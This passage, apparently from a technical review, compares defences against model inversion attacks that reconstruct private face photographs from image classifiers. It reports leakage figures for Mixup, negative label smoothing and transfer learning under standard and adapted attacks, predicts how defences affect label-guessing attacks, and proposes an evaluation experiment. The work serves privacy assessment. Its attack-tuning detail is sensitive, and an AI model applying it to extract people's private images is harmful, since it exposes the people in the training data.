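| Transfer learning | 15.1% | 45.9% | 13.1% | 33.8% |
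| Mixup | 48.8% | 90.6% | 33.1% | 71.9% |

Negative label smoothing looked like the best of these defences under the standard attack but lost most of its advantage under the adapted one. The adapted attack's reconstructions were also closer to the private photographs, with the distance measured by a separate face-recognition network falling from 1.22 to 0.80. That is about the same distance as for the undefended model under the standard attack. The extra successes are therefore less likely to have merely fooled the evaluation model, though some could still be false positives that people would reject.

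The choice of evaluation model can reverse a comparison. The adaptive-attack study included a classifier that was itself trained on altered pictures. Under the standard attack, its leakage was 67.6% when measured with the standard evaluation model, below the undefended classifier's 82.3%. When measured with the robust evaluation model, its leakage was 93.4%, about twice the undefended classifier's 46.3%. The study doesn't treat either measurement as the true one, so an assessor should report both.

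The same changes don't help in every case. On CelebA, they raised leakage under Mixup from 25.6% to 66.8%, but leakage under negative label smoothing only from 34.0% to 35.9%. Applying them to IF-GMI lowered most of its scores on FaceScrub, where the standard version already reached 97.6% on the undefended classifier and 76.1% on the one with Mixup. Adapting to a defence therefore means trying several attacks, losses and learning rates, and keeping the highest score.

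### Hidden information and missing information

The two studies suggest that negative label smoothing mostly hides information about faces without removing it from the model. One explains why the standard search stops early, and the other is much more successful on FaceScrub because it keeps the search running. A developer who relied on the standard attack's results of 10% or 16% would badly underestimate the risk.

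The case against Mixup is less complete because the two studies used different strengths. *Confidently Wrong* set Mixup's parameter to 2.5, while the study of adaptive attacks used 0.4. About half of the blended pictures are at least 90% one photograph at 0.4, compared with only about 3% at 2.5. The stronger version could hold up better against the adaptive attacks, but *Confidently Wrong* didn't test them. Its 10.9% result applies only to the standard version of PPA and may not be an upper limit on the leak.

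Transfer learning kept more of its protection against the adapted attack, which reached 46%, less than half its score on the undefended classifier. But the defended model became very easy to fool. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.0005 reduced its accuracy from 89% to zero, while the undefended model was still 85% accurate. Across the models in the adaptive-attack study, those that were harder to fool generally leaked more. The researchers leave open whether any practical defence can avoid this trade-off.

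### What the defences might do to label guesses

None of these studies ran SecretGen's label predictor on a classifier with one of the training defences. What follows are untested predictions.

**False confidence** could corrupt the pseudo-label. The predictor averages confidences over 200 completions, so it can detect a weak signal that appears in all of them. Suppose 417's wall gives class 417 a raw score of 6 every time, a different stranger-like match scores 8 in each completion, and the other 998 classes score 0. Ignoring the cut-outs, class 417's average confidence is 0.092 and no other class reaches 0.004, so the attacker guesses correctly. If the defence triples every raw score, class 417's average falls to 0.0025 while each one-off match averages 0.0050, so the attacker picks the wrong person.

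The attacker could undo this change by dividing the scores by 3. An attacker with only black-box access could do the same if the service returned unrounded confidences, by raising each confidence to the power $1/3$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A real defence changes more than the scale of the scores, so undoing the scaling might leave some of the damage in place.

**Random erasing** could help or hinder the attacker. Erasing the wall during training should weaken its link with person 417. But when the erased part covers the face, the model has to learn to recognise 417 from the hair and the wall, which is exactly what the attacker uses it to do. Erasing only the background would be a more promising defence against label guesses.

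**Mixup** may even help the attacker. It trains the model to divide its confidence between the people in a blended picture, and a completion also combines two people, since it places an invented face in 417's surroundings. If the model consistently assigns 417 some confidence because of the wall, averaging will reveal it. But Mixup blends whole pictures, while a completion joins separate regions, so the effect may not carry over.

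Reducing overfitting should make guesses worse, since Yuan and colleagues found that longer training made them better. Transfer learning might reduce overfitting by leaving fewer layers to train, but it could also fail because frozen layers trained on everyday objects may be good at recognising walls and gardens. BiDO has a similar weakness because it preserves whatever predicts the label, which for some people includes the background.

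Differentially private training deserves a separate test. Zhou and colleagues note that it protects the participation of single records but doesn't hide what a class looks like overall. It should suppress a detail such as a wall that appears in one of 417 photographs, but the wall is much harder to hide if it appears in 20 of them.

**Robust Privacy** would probably do less against SecretGen than against BREP-MI, because SecretGen's predictor compares completely different faces and doesn't rely on tiny edits that change the predicted class. The service would still withhold the confidences, so the attacker would have to count predicted classes and could miss weak signals. **Quantization** should preserve strong links between people and backgrounds as long as the classifier stays accurate, though coarse rounding might erase weak ones.

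### An experiment that would settle it

One experiment could test most of these predictions. The assessor would train the same architecture on the same private photographs, once without a defence and once with each defence, and choose settings that give similar test accuracy. Every attack would use the same masked photographs and the same generator, which would be trained without the target model's features so that the defence can't change the inpainting baseline.

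For each classifier, the assessor would then:

1. Run the label predictor and record how often it is right and where the true label ranks.
2. Repeat this with several temperatures, choosing among them on a substitute classifier whose labels the attacker would know.
3. Complete the photographs with the true label, with the pseudo-label and by inpainting alone, using adapted searches as well as the standard one.
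4. Score all the completions with both a standard and a robust evaluation model.

If a defence lowers the label-informed score but the predictor stays equally accurate, the defence has blocked the search without weakening the link between person and background. If the predictor gets worse at every temperature, the defence has probably weakened that link. The share of the label's benefit that the attacker keeps, $K$, is a poor guide here. When a defence pushes the label-informed score down to nearly the inpainting score, the denominator of $K$ is close to zero, so $K$ can take almost any value.

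To separate the possible effects of random erasing, the assessor could train three more classifiers, one with faces erased, one with backgrounds erased and one with both erased. The assessor could also paste each person's background behind other people's faces and measure how much confidence the model still assigns to the person the background came from. That test needs no generator, so a developer could run it on every candidate model before choosing a defence.
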